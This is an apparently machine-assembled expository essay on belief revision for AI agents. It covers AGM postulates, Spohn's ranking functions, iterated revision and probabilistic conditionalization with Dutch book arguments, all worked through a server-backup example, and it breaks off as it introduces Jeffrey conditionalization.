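# How AI Agents Should Revise Beliefs: Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Updating

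## What it means for an agent to revise a belief

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that conflicts with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew in the mid-1980s out of older work by computer scientists, who wanted procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, who wanted criteria for rational changes of theory and of probability. Software agents also need procedures for updating, because they work with information that is incomplete, changeable and sometimes contradictory (Almeida and Casals, *From Doyle to AGM*, 2026). Two formal accounts of belief revision are probabilistic updating, which measures belief with numbers between 0 and 1, and ranking functions, which measure disbelief with whole numbers. A third, AGM theory,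 dates from 1985 and treats belief as yes-or-no. It supplies most of the vocabulary for comparing them.

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a company's servers. It believes that last night's backup is intact (B) and that its tool for checking backups works (S), so it plans to wipe an old disk. Then the tool reports that the backup is corrupt. If a working tool never reports corruption in an intact backup, B and S cannot both be true, and the agent has to stop treating at least one of them as settled.

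A possible world is one complete way things could be, for the questions the agent is considering. Two yes-or-no questions give four worlds:

- B and S: the backup is intact and the tool works. The agent believed this until the report came.
- B and not-S: the backup is intact, and a faulty tool has raised a false alarm.
- Not-B and S: the backup is corrupt, and the tool has caught it.
- Not-B and not-S: the backup is corrupt, and a faulty tool is right by accident.

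The report excludes the first world. Logic gives the agent no help in choosing among the other three.

### Belief, credence and commitment

*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) compares two common ways to describe the agent's attitude to B. Plain belief is a yes-or-no attitude: the agent believes B, disbelieves it by believing its negation, or suspends judgment. Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.97 in B leaves open whether the agent will stop checking and wipe the disk. Plain belief settles that question but has no degrees, although an agent may give up some plain beliefs more readily than others. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* cautions that a manageable model of both the logical and the probabilistic side of belief change has proved hard to build.

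In Isaac Levi's view (1999, *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*), a state of belief is a commitment that includes consequences the believer has not yet drawn. In his example, Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he has not worked it out. When he does, his performance improves but his commitments don't change. Similarly, if the maintenance agent believes B, and believes that the old disk is safe to wipe whenever the backup is intact, it is committed to the disk being safe to wipe, whether or not any process has drawn the inference. A new line in its log may therefore record either a change of mind or an inference from commitments it already had.

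To hold a "full belief" in Levi's sense is to rule out its falsehood as a serious possibility. He argued that even a credence of 1 falls short of this. If a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, the probability that the game ends after finitely many tosses is 1, yet an endless run of tails remains possible. Plain belief need not be so strong, but it is still a commitment that the agent treats as settled when it reasons and plans, until it revises it. Levi thought that an agent should have a good reason to revise a commitment, but he did not regard such revisions as exceptional.

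### The three operations of AGM theory

AGM theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who represented an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members imply. This is an idealization, since no real agent draws every consequence. Levi makes sense of it by interpreting K as the set of sentences the agent is committed to. An agent can change K in three ways.

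Expansion, written K + p, adds p and its consequences to K and removes nothing. An agent that believes S and has no view about B expands its beliefs when the tool reports that the backup is fine.

Contraction, written K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its negation. Suppose the agent believes B, that the backup is intact, because of a log entry, and then discovers that the entry belongs to another server. It should stop believing B, but it has no reason to believe that the backup is corrupt. Contraction adds to the worlds the agent considers possible, which now include "not-B and S" as well as "B and S".

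Revision, written K * p, adopts p and drops whatever conflicts with it. The Levi identity defines revision by means of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise a belief, the agent first gives up the negation of the new information (contraction) and then adds the information itself (expansion). In the backup case, the new information p is "B and S are not both true", so the agent contracts by "B and S" and then expands by p. Expansion is mechanical, and contraction is the hard part, as Huber observes.

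Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson then proposed postulates, which are conditions that any acceptable revision must meet. One of them, closure, requires the new belief set, like the old one, to contain all its logical consequences. The others are easiest to understand through examples.

| Postulate | What it requires | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Success | After revising by p, the agent believes p. | An agent that revises by "the backup is corrupt" must believe that it is corrupt. |
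| Inclusion | Revision adds nothing beyond what p and the old beliefs jointly imply. | On learning that the backup started late, the agent may not also begin to believe that the network failed. |
| Vacuity | If p conflicts with no old belief, revision is simply expansion. | The late start conflicts with nothing, so the agent adds it, with its consequences, and stops there. |
| Preservation | If p conflicts with no old belief, the agent keeps all its old beliefs. | The late start gives the agent no licence to drop B. |
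| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is the new belief set. | Having accepted that B and S are not both true, the agent cannot go on believing both. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. | "B and S are not both true" and "the backup is corrupt or the tool is faulty" lead to the same beliefs. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists vacuity where Huber lists preservation, but the choice makes no difference given the other postulates. Inclusion stops the agent from adding more than expansion would, and preservation stops it from ending up with less, so together they give vacuity.

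These postulates constrain revision very little when p contradicts K. A contradiction implies every sentence, so K + p contains the whole language and inclusion rules nothing out, while vacuity and preservation do not apply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent could satisfy the AGM postulates by discarding all its old beliefs whenever a conflict arises and keeping only p and its consequences. A maintenance agent that revised this way would forget which servers it maintains when a corruption report contradicted its beliefs.

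Recovery, a postulate for contraction, is the most disputed postulate in the field. It requires an agent that gives up p and then adds it again to regain all its old beliefs. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any child. When a reliable source confirms that she did have a child, recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, even though the novel was their only source. One remedy is to store only the beliefs that the agent holds independently, called a belief base, and to drop derived beliefs that lose their support. Contraction on such bases does not satisfy recovery.

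### Which belief goes first

To choose between B and S the agent needs an entrenchment ordering, an order that determines which beliefs it gives up first. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should part most readily with beliefs of little explanatory power or informational value, so that a law of nature normally outlasts a single observation. The ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

- It is transitive.
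- No belief is more entrenched than anything it implies.
- A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
- Sentences that the agent does not believe sit at the bottom, provided its beliefs are consistent.
- Only logical truths sit at the top.

According to Huber, an agent revises by p by keeping every belief more entrenched than the negation of p, adding p, and drawing the consequences. In the backup case, the negation of p is "B and S". The second and third conditions make this conjunction as entrenched as the less entrenched of its parts. If B is less entrenched than S, the agent keeps S and concludes that the backup is corrupt. If S is less entrenched than B, it keeps B and concludes that the tool is at fault. If the two are equally entrenched, it loses both beliefs, though it may still hold that at least one of them is true.

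Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that, with two further postulates about conjunctions added, every ordering of this kind yields a revision that satisfies all the postulates, and every such revision comes from some ordering of this kind. Adam Grove proved the same for a more visual model, in which nested spheres of possible worlds surround the worlds consistent with the agent's current beliefs. To revise by p, the agent moves to the nearest worlds where p is true.

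A working agent still needs a way to obtain its ordering. Almeida and Casals list this among the main obstacles to implementation, since AGM theory requires the ordering but offers little guidance on how to get it from users, data or experts. Gärdenfors's own criterion, how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, is risky for the maintenance agent because a belief can be useful without being well supported by evidence. Much of the agent's routine depends on S, so an agent using this criterion would tend to keep S and distrust the backup, even after a month of false alarms.

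### Weak evidence and second revisions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success is the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. It gives the newest input priority over everything the agent believed before. If the input is "the backup is corrupt", the agent must believe it whether the report came from a reliable tool or one with a long record of false alarms. A designer can reduce this problem by using as input only the fact that the tool reported corruption, as in the three outcomes above, and letting the agent's other beliefs follow from the ordering. But the agent then cannot record how strong the evidence was. Suppose it receives the same input, "B and S are not both true", ten times. After the first time it already believes the input, so by vacuity the other nine leave its belief set unchanged.

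Later models drop the success postulate. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a conflicting input only if the input has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. Makinson's screened revision gives the agent a set of core beliefs that no input can remove. Selective revision lets it accept part of what an input states and ignore the rest. All three allow the maintenance agent to disbelieve its tool, but screened revision shows the danger of this. Suppose B is a core belief. If the agent trusts the tool enough to make S a core belief too, it will always dismiss corruption reports; otherwise, it will always blame the tool. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a report, but not give the whole report a little weight.

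The other gap appears when the agent has to revise her beliefs a second time. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always reliable, and she holds the belief about Wednesday least firmly. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable. She has no basis for choosing between these, because her old ordering guided the first revision, and that revision gave her new beliefs but no new ordering.

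The same happens in the four-world example. If S is the more entrenched belief, the agent concludes that the backup is corrupt and moves to "not-B and S". When a test restore succeeds an hour later, the agent has to revise by B. It could conclude that the tool is faulty, or that the tool works and it misread the report, which would return it to the world it started from. AGM theory has no rule connecting the ordering after a revision to the ordering before it, so it permits either conclusion.

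Darwiche and Pearl proposed four additional postulates for repeated revision in 1997. Their guiding idea was that revising by p should preserve the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among the worlds where p is false, changing only the position of one group relative to the other. This rules out much arbitrary reordering, but it does not decide the backup case. The first report excluded "B and S" and allowed "B and not-S", so the two candidates fall in different groups. Because "B and S" was the nearer of the two beforehand, none of the four postulates determines which is nearer afterwards. That depends on how far the first report pushed "B and S" back, which ranking functions express as a whole number.

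### Two senses of rigidity

The word "rigidity" has two almost unrelated meanings in discussions of belief change. The formal one belongs to probability theory. Levi takes the term "rigidity conditions" from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An update satisfies them if it changes the agent's credences in a chosen set of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses but leaves every credence conditional on those hypotheses unchanged. Such an update can still change the agent's mind considerably. Let S be the hypothesis that the tool works, and suppose the agent's credence in B is 0.99 if S is true and 0.5 if it is false. If its credence in S drops from 0.95 to 0.6 while those two conditional credences stay fixed, its credence in B falls from about 0.97 to about 0.79.

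An agent shows unwarranted rigidity when it changes a belief less than the evidence justifies. If it keeps planning around B after five failed test restores, its conduct is at fault, whichever formalism it uses.

An agent may need to give up a belief without becoming certain of the contrary. In AGM theory, contraction does this by removing B without adding its negation. But contraction starts from an instruction to remove B, and AGM theory has no rule for when evidence should trigger that instruction. For example, a report from an unreliable tool may be too weak to establish that the backup is corrupt but strong enough to make wiping the disk reckless. The simplest form of probabilistic updating has a related problem, because it makes the agent certain of whatever it learns and cannot lower that certainty later.

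A single revision may not show an observer whether an agent is unwarrantedly rigid. Suppose two agents both keep B after the corruption report and blame the tool. One does so because nine of the tool's last ten alarms were false, while the other would have blamed the tool whatever its record. Both have an ordering that places S below B, both satisfy every AGM postulate in this revision, and their logs for the night look the same. To tell them apart, an observer needs a standard for how much the report should have changed each agent's beliefs, and has to see how each responds to stronger evidence.

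## Ranking functions: grading disbelief in whole numbers

An entrenchment ordering can place B (the backup is intact) below S (the checking tool works), but it does not record how much more firmly the maintenance agent holds S. In 1988 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed recording this difference in numbers. A ranking function, written κ (kappa), gives every possible world a rank for how strongly the agent disbelieves that it is the actual world. Rank 0 means no disbelief, and at least one world must have it.

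Suppose the agent gives rank 0 to "B and S", 3 to "B and not-S", 2 to "not-B and S", and 5 to "not-B and not-S". A proposition takes the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. "The backup is corrupt" is true in worlds ranked 2 and 5, so its rank is 2. In other words, a proposition is only as hard to believe as the easiest way for it to be true. Huber, in *Ranking Theory*, defines ranking functions by three axioms, where W is the set of all worlds and ∅ is the contradiction, which is true in none of them:

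- κ(W) = 0
- κ(∅) = ∞
- κ(A or C) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(C)

### Belief, firmness and conditional belief

The numbers measure disbelief, so the agent believes A if not-A has a rank above 0, and that rank is the firmness of the belief. Here the agent believes B with firmness 2 and S with firmness 3. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgment about A. They can't both have a positive rank, because some world has rank 0 and either A or not-A is true there.

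These definitions guarantee that the agent's beliefs include all their logical consequences. Suppose the agent believes A and C, so not-A and not-C both have positive ranks. The conjunction "A and C" is false exactly when not-A or not-C is true. By the third axiom, the rank of "not-A or not-C" is the smaller of two positive numbers, which is positive, so the agent believes the conjunction. If A implies D, then A is false in every world where D is false. Not-D therefore ranks at least as high as not-A, and the agent believes D too. Equivalently, the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at rank 0.

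Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn point out in *Ranking Theory* that one can count a proposition as believed only if its negation ranks above some threshold higher than 0. With a threshold of 2, the maintenance agent would still believe S but would no longer believe B. Its beliefs would remain consistent and closed under consequence, because the reasoning above works for any threshold. A probability threshold does not guarantee this, since two propositions can each exceed it while their conjunction does not.

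The rank of X conditional on A is the rank of the two together minus the rank of A:

κ(X | A) = κ(X and A) − κ(A)

For example, κ(not-S | not-B) = 5 − 2 = 3. Given B, the rank of not-S is also 3, so the agent's trust in its tool does not depend on the state of the backup.

Conditional beliefs guide revision, and they differ from beliefs in "if–then" sentences that are true whenever their first part is false. The agent believes "the backup is intact or the tool is faulty", because the only world that makes this false has rank 2. That sentence is logically equivalent to "if the backup is corrupt, the tool is faulty". But the agent accepts it only because it thinks that the backup is intact. Conditional on the backup being corrupt, it believes that the tool works. In an example from Kern-Isberner and colleagues, a reasoner believes that Tweety is not a penguin, and so accepts "if Tweety is a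 penguin, it can fly". Conditional on Tweety being a penguin, however, the reasoner believes that Tweety can't fly.

### Updating the ranks

The simplest update rule is plain conditionalization, which applies when the agent becomes certain of A. It subtracts κ(A) from the rank of every world where A is true and assigns infinite rank to every other world. If the maintenance agent became certain that the backup was corrupt, "not-B and S" would have rank 0, "not-B and not-S" would have rank 3, and both worlds with an intact backup would have infinite rank.

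Spohn's more general rule, written A→n, makes the agent believe A with firmness n:

- If A is true in a world, subtract κ(A) from its rank.
- If A is false in a world, subtract κ(not-A) from its rank and add n.

Suppose the tool reports corruption and the agent adopts not-B with firmness 1. The rank of not-B is 2, so the two worlds with a corrupt backup drop by 2, to 0 and 3. The rank of B is 0, so the two worlds with an intact backup rise by 1, to 1 and 4. The last column below shows the ranks if a test restore then succeeds and the agent adopts B with firmness 2.

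| World | Start | After not-B→1 | After B→2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and S | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and not-S | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| not-B and S | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| not-B and not-S | 5 | 3 | 5 |

After the report, the agent only just believes that the backup is corrupt. The rule keeps the distance between the ranks within each pair of worlds the same, so it satisfies a rigidity condition: every rank conditional on B or on not-B is unchanged. The firmness of S also stays at 3, because S did not depend on B before the report.

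The number n sets how firmly the agent holds the belief after the update, not how far the report should shift it, so applying not-B→1 a second time changes nothing. To update by the strength of the evidence, the agent needs a variant of the rule.

A designer also has to choose which proposition the agent adopts. Suppose it adopts "B and S are not both true" with firmness n, instead of not-B. The ranks become n for "B and S", 1 for "B and not-S", 0 for "not-B and S", and 3 for "not-B and not-S". The agent again concludes that the backup is corrupt, but if n is at least 1, the firmness of S falls from 3 to 1. The report has made the agent less firm in disbelieving that the tool is faulty, which adopting not-B directly did not do.

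### Why repeated revision now works

AGM theory left open whether the agent should blame the tool or its own reading of the report once the test restore succeeded. With ranks, the answer depends on n, the firmness with which the agent accepted the report. When the agent adopts B, it moves to the lower-ranked of the two worlds with an intact backup, "B and S" at n and "B and not-S" at 1. If n is 2 or more, it blames the tool. If n is 1, the two worlds have equal rank and it leaves the question open. If the agent had started with a firmness of 5 in S, "B and not-S" would have been at 3 after the report. With n at 1 or 2, the agent would then go back to "B and S" and conclude that it had misread the report.

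Huber treats the case of Sophia the same way. She heard a forecast of rain for two days and then saw a sunny Tuesday. At first she believes with firmness 7 that forecasts are always right and with firmness 5 that Tuesday will be rainy. She accepts with firmness 13 that the forecast predicts rain. In the resulting ranking, the lowest-ranked worlds with a sunny Tuesday have rank 7, and in them she heard correctly and the forecast was wrong. The sunny-Tuesday worlds in which she misheard all rank at least 18. So when Tuesday turns out sunny, she concludes that forecasts are not always right and goes back to expecting sun on Wednesday. With other starting numbers, she might have doubted her hearing instead.

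In both cases an update turns one complete ranking into another, which the next input can then update. AGM revision produces no new ordering, and Spohn, in *Ranks AGM Style*, thought that a theory should not be called a theory of belief revision until it did.

Hunter (2013) argues in *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* that an agent with only a rule for updating the order of worlds, without numbers, could not always undo a mistake. His case, adapted to the backup, has two agents, Ann and Bob, who both put "B and S" first. Ann puts the other three worlds level with each other. Bob puts the two worlds with a corrupt backup next, level with each other, and "B and not-S" last. Both then learn that the backup is corrupt. If they keep the order within the corrupt worlds and within the intact ones, they arrive at the same order, with the corrupt worlds first, then "B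 and S", then "B and not-S". When the report turns out to be an error, no rule can return both agents to their original orders, because their states are now identical.

Ranks preserve the difference between Ann and Bob. Suppose "B and not-S" has rank 1 for Ann and 2 for Bob, and both give rank 1 to the corrupt worlds. After not-B→1, the rank of "B and not-S" is still 1 higher than that of "B and S" for Ann and 2 higher for Bob. Adopting B with firmness 1 then restores each starting point exactly. The last column of the table above shows such a reversal. With finite ranks, an agent can always undo an update by restoring the proposition's old firmness.

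### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for repeated revision each have a version about beliefs and an equivalent version about the order of worlds.

| Postulate | Beliefs after two inputs | Order of worlds after one input |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If the later input implies the earlier one, the agent's beliefs are the same as if only the later one had arrived. | Worlds where the input is true keep their order. |
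| DP2 | If the later input contradicts the earlier one, the agent's beliefs are the same as if only the later one had arrived. | Worlds where the input is false keep their order. |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe A on learning C, it also believes A on learning first A and then C. | If a world where the input is true was ahead of one where it is false, it stays ahead. |
| DP4 | If the agent would still consider A possible on learning C, it also does on learning first A and then C. | If a world where the input is true was at least level with one where it is false, it does not fall behind. |

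Huber reports that ranking theory satisfies DP1 through DP4. For the rule A→n, this is correct when n is finite and at least as high as the firmness of any existing belief in A. The rule shifts all the worlds where A is true by one amount and all the worlds where A is false by another, so the order within each group stays the same, which satisfies DP1 and DP2. DP3 and DP4 require that the worlds where A is false never become more plausible relative to the worlds where A is true. If the agent did not already believe A, this can't happen, because the rule raises the ranks of the worlds where A is false by n, while the ranks of the A-worlds fall or stay the same.

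But suppose the agent believes S with firmness 3 and readopts it with firmness 1. The two worlds with a faulty tool move from 3 and 5 to 1 and 3, so "B and not-S" becomes more plausible than "not-B and S", which stays at 2. A corruption report would previously have left the agent trusting its tool, but now it makes the agent blame the tool, contrary to DP3. This is a weak objection to the rule because the postulates are about learning, and an agent whose firmness in S drops from 3 to 1 has lost confidence in S.

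DP2 is the disputed one. Hunter defends it by arguing that a later piece of information wipes out an earlier one that it contradicts. This is harder to accept when a single message contains several facts. Suppose the maintenance agent has no view about a backup job or the network, and then accepts the message "the job finished and the network is up" with firmness 2. The world where both are true stays at rank 0 and the other three go to 2. The agent then learns that the network is down. The two remaining worlds are both at rank 2, so the agent no longer believes that the job finished. DP2 requires this result because the agent had no view about the job before the message, even though the news about the network had no obvious bearing on the job.

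A defender of DP2 can reply that the message contained two inputs. Suppose the agent adopts "the job finished" and "the network is up" one after the other, each with firmness 2. The world where both are false then has rank 4, and the two mixed worlds have rank 2. On learning that the network is down, the agent still believes that the job finished, and DP2 holds at every step. This reply works, but DP2 doesn't specify when to split a message, so the agent has to decide. If the error about the network shows that someone made up the whole message, the agent should drop both claims, as the reader of the Cleopatra novel should have done.

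### Rank infinity

An agent rules out a proposition at rank infinity altogether, and under A→n no evidence can lower that rank. The rule would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined, so Huber's statement of it keeps anything at infinity there. If the maintenance agent responds to the corruption report by plain conditionalization on not-B, it can never believe B again, however many test restores succeed. Plain conditionalization also violates DP2, because it moves every world with an intact backup to infinity and so erases the order among them.

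Even conditional ranks need a special convention when the condition has rank infinity. Goldszmidt and Pearl suggested that everything should then have rank infinity. Huber instead gives rank 0 to every consistent proposition, so an agent that conditions on something it had ruled out suspends judgment about everything contingent. Under either convention, the agent has no useful plan for what to believe if it was wrong to rule something out.

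Huber calls a ranking function regular if only the contradiction has rank infinity. Regular ranking functions exist for any set of propositions, however large, whereas a probability function must sometimes give probability 0 to something that could be true. Spohn's original version did not allow rank infinity for worlds. It gave each world an ordinal, a number from the counting sequence extended past all the finite numbers. Spohn recalls in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* that he first called these functions "ordinal conditional functions". Leaving infinity out is the safer default for an agent that must sometimes give up what it treats as settled, because the agent can still come to believe any consistent proposition and can give up any certainty except a logical truth.

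### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Huber suggests counting sources to explain what it means to disbelieve something to degree 3 rather than 4. The rank of A is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to report A before the agent stopped disbelieving it. On this reading, two such reports of corruption would make the maintenance agent suspend judgment about the backup. Real sources are seldom independent and vary in reliability, so Huber treats the minimal source as a theoretical unit.

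*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Matthias Hild and Spohn, 2008) shows how to recover an agent's ranks from its behaviour when it gives up one belief after another, without relying on imaginary sources. In ranking theory, giving up a belief A, called contraction, follows the rule A→0, which leaves the agent with no opinion about A.

For example, suppose an observer can see what the maintenance agent believes but not its ranks, and has it contract first by B and then by S. The first contraction lowers the two worlds with a corrupt backup by 2, so the ranks, in the order of the table, become 0, 3, 0 and 3. The second lowers the two worlds with a faulty tool by 3, so all four worlds end at 0 and the agent no longer has an opinion about either the backup or the tool. If "not-B and not-S" had started at 6 instead of 5, it would have ended at 1, and the agent would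 still believe that at least one of B and S is true. If "not-B and not-S" had started at 4, "B and not-S" would have ended at 1, and the agent would believe that if the backup is intact, the tool works.

The observer can therefore tell from yes-or-no beliefs alone whether the distance between two worlds is smaller than, equal to or larger than the distance between two others. Enough of these comparisons determine all the ranks up to a choice of unit, so doubling every rank would not change the agent's behaviour. According to Kern-Isberner and colleagues, sequences of two contractions are enough. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007) also gives a complete list of the laws that an agent's contractions must obey for the method to apply.

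This gives the numbers a meaning, provided that the agent obeys those laws. It does not give a designer the right starting numbers, and an agent with absurd ranks would pass the measurement as easily as one with sensible ranks. One also cannot compare ranks between agents without fixing a common unit, because a firmness of 3 in one agent may be weaker than a firmness of 2 in another. Kern-Isberner and colleagues liken this to the old problem in economics of comparing one person's utility with another's.

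### The argument from accuracy

One argument for using ranking functions starts from consistency. *Belief Revision II* (Huber 2013) presents a theorem that an agent's beliefs are, and will always remain, consistent and closed under logical consequence if and only if its degrees of entrenchment form a ranking function and it updates by the ranking rules. An agent that wants all its beliefs to be true needs them to be consistent, so it has a reason to follow the rules. But the theorem gives no such reason to someone who denies that rational beliefs must be closed under consequence, as many defenders of probability do.

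*An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory* (Raidl and Spohn, 2020) defends ranking theory on the basis of accuracy, a standard that those defenders use themselves. The philosopher James Joyce had argued that credences which break the laws of probability are needlessly inaccurate, because some probability function is at least as close to the truth in every world and closer in some. Ranks are not numbers between 0 and 1, so this argument does not apply to them directly. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy developed a version based only on which of two propositions the agent finds more credible. Such comparisons can be made with two-sided ranks. The two-sided rank of A is κ(not-A) minus κ(A), which is positive if the agent believes A, negative if it disbelieves A, and 0 if it suspends judgment.

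Fitelson and McCarthy give an agent two penalty points for placing a falsehood above a truth and one point for placing them level. An ordering of propositions is defective if some other ordering gets no more points in any world and fewer in at least one. Orderings that come from a probability function are not defective if the function gives every world a positive probability. Fitelson showed that orderings that come from ranks can be defective.

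In the backup example, "the backup is corrupt" and "the backup is corrupt and the tool works" both have a two-sided rank of −2, so the agent finds them equally credible. If the backup is corrupt and the tool is faulty, only the first proposition is true, and the agent loses a point for finding them equally credible. It would never lose a point for finding "the backup is corrupt" more credible, because that proposition is true whenever the longer one is.

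Raidl and Spohn reply that the scoring already leans towards probability, because Fitelson and McCarthy derive their charges from a condition on expected error under a probability function. They propose a different measure. A comparison is right if it puts a truth above a falsehood, wrong if it puts a falsehood above a truth, and neutral if it puts the two level. They then make four demands:

- Considerations of accuracy should not dictate the order of individual worlds.
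- The agent should make as few wrong comparisons as possible.
- It should make as many right comparisons as possible.
- It should avoid "logical flaws", which are pairs of comparisons that cannot both be right in any world.

These demands conflict, so Raidl and Spohn set priorities. They compare only orders that agree about the individual worlds. The best order first minimizes wrong comparisons in as many worlds as possible, then maximizes right comparisons in those worlds, and then does the same for the remaining worlds. A logical flaw counts as a wrong comparison if there is a more credible world in which neither comparison in the pair is right. They prove that, for any finite set of worlds, the best orders are exactly those that come from regular ranking functions.

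One attraction of the result is that an agent with ranks always has a chance of making no wrong comparisons, while an agent with probabilities may not. If three worlds are equally probable, the agent finds each less credible than its negation, so whichever world is actual, it has judged a falsehood more credible than a truth. Raidl and Spohn think that a standard of accuracy should leave perfect accuracy possible. That is a fair demand on a set of beliefs, but it is less compelling for comparisons, because someone who doubts each outcome of a fair three-way draw has made no obvious mistake.

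The argument depends heavily on the demand about logical flaws, which is the hardest to accept. Putting "the backup is corrupt" above "the backup is corrupt and the tool works" is right in one world and wrong in none, so the demand for right comparisons favours it. Raidl and Spohn's measure nevertheless penalizes it. An agent that makes this comparison will also put "the backup is corrupt" above "the backup is corrupt and the tool is faulty". The two comparisons can't both be right, and in the more credible world where the backup is intact, neither is. But neither can ever be wrong, and it seems sensible to find a proposition more credible than the same proposition with a further condition added. Raidl and Spohn concede that they motivated this demand less convincingly than the others, and that they tailored their measure to ranks.

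Even if one grants all four demands, the argument supports only part of ranking theory. The two-sided order depends on the order of the worlds, not on the distances between them, so the maintenance agent would score just as well with ranks of 0, 50, 1 and 90 as with 0, 3, 2 and 5. Raidl and Spohn also leave conditional ranks aside. But the distances and conditional ranks allow an agent to revise repeatedly and undo its mistakes, and Hunter's case shows that an order alone does not. Raidl and Spohn conclude that each plausible account of degrees of belief can have an accuracy measure that suits it, so accuracy alone cannot decide between ranks and probabilities.

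## Probabilistic updating and the problem of certainty

Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities, an agent that learns something new assigns it probability 1 and its negation probability 0. Further updates by the same rule can't change either value. A ranking function has only one such permanent value, rank infinity, and a designer can leave it out.

Philosophers call the rule conditionalization. The probability of H conditional on E, written P(H | E), is the share of E's probability that falls on cases where H is also true. An agent that learns E and nothing else adopts its old conditional probabilities as its new credences, P′:

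P′(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0

The trouble follows in two lines:

- If P(H) = 1, then P(H and E) = P(E), so P(H | E) = 1.
- P(E | E) = 1, so E reaches 1 when the agent learns it and, by the line above, stays there under every later update.

Likewise, if P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0, so no evidence E can raise the probability of H.

Suppose the maintenance agent has a credence of 0.99 in B (the backup is intact) and 0.999 in S (the checking tool works), and treats the two as independent. The tool reports corruption, and the agent conditionalizes on not-B, so its credence in B drops to 0. It stays at 0 however many test restores then succeed, provided the agent had allowed some small chance that a corrupt backup would pass them. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, describes a scientist who conditionalizes on the outcome of an experiment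 and then learns that her assistant misreported it. She too cannot revise her first conclusion by conditionalizing.

### The Dutch book argument

The main argument for conditionalization uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee it a loss. In a simple case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent pays $1.02 for a pair of bets that are certain to pay exactly $1 in total. The argument for conditionalization uses bets placed at different times.

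Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example whose numbers also suit an old and unreliable server. The agent gives a probability of 1/5 to the tool reporting corruption tonight, 1/5 to the backup being corrupt, and 1/10 to both. The probability of corruption given a report is therefore 1/2. But the agent plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 if a report arrives. A bookie who knows the plan can do the following:

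1. Before the check runs, the bookie sells the agent a ticket for $0.02 that pays $0.10 if the tool reports corruption.
2. At the same time, the bookie buys a ticket from the agent for $0.50 that pays $1 if the backup is corrupt. They agree to cancel this bet if no report arrives.
3. If a report arrives, the bookie sells the agent a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the backup is corrupt.

If no report arrives, the agent loses the two cents it paid for the first ticket. If a report arrives, it makes eight cents on the first ticket but loses ten by buying back for 60 cents what it sold for 50. Either way it loses two cents, whatever the state of the backup. In general, if the planned credence is too high by an amount d, the agent loses d × P(E). If the planned credence is too low, the bookie takes the other side of each bet.

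David Lewis proved this result in 1972, and Paul Teller published it the following year. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent that obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes. Levi and other philosophers object that a sensible agent would foresee the loss and refuse the bets. Refusing would save the two cents, but the agent would still value a ticket at 50 cents on the condition that a report arrives, while planning to value it at 60 cents when one does.

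The argument makes three assumptions that matter here. One is that the agent has a plan for how it will update. As *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out, an agent that picks new credences after learning something, without following a rule fixed in advance, is not vulnerable to this Dutch book. The bookie has to know at step 1 whether the new credence will be too high or too low. A software agent often has a fixed rule in its code, so the argument applies to it more directly than to most people.

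The argument also assumes that the agent will become certain of exactly one proposition from a list drawn up beforehand and learn nothing else. It shows how the agent should adjust its other credences if it becomes certain of the report, but it gives no reason to become certain of anything.

Finally, Lewis assumed that the agent becomes certain only of things that are true. Suppose the agent misreads its log and thinks a report has arrived when none has. The bookie cancels the second bet, but the agent still buys the third ticket. If the backup is corrupt, the agent ends the night 38 cents ahead. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2022) proves a version of the theorem that allows for such mistakes, and *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew, 2020) derives it from a more general argument. An agent that is certain of a falsehood will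 accept very bad bets on it, which gives the bookie another way to profit.

These results strengthen the case for conditionalization, but they also make it harder to accept that an agent can never take back its evidence. That would be harmless if all evidence were true, but an agent that can be certain of a falsehood needs a way to correct the mistake.

### Jeffrey conditionalization

Richard Jeffrey thought that claims about the world rarely, if ever, deserve a credence of 1. He proposed a rule for evidence that changes the agent's credences without making it certain of anything. The agent starts with a partition, a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience gives each of them a new probability, P′(Eᵢ), and the agent then computes its credence in any other proposition H:

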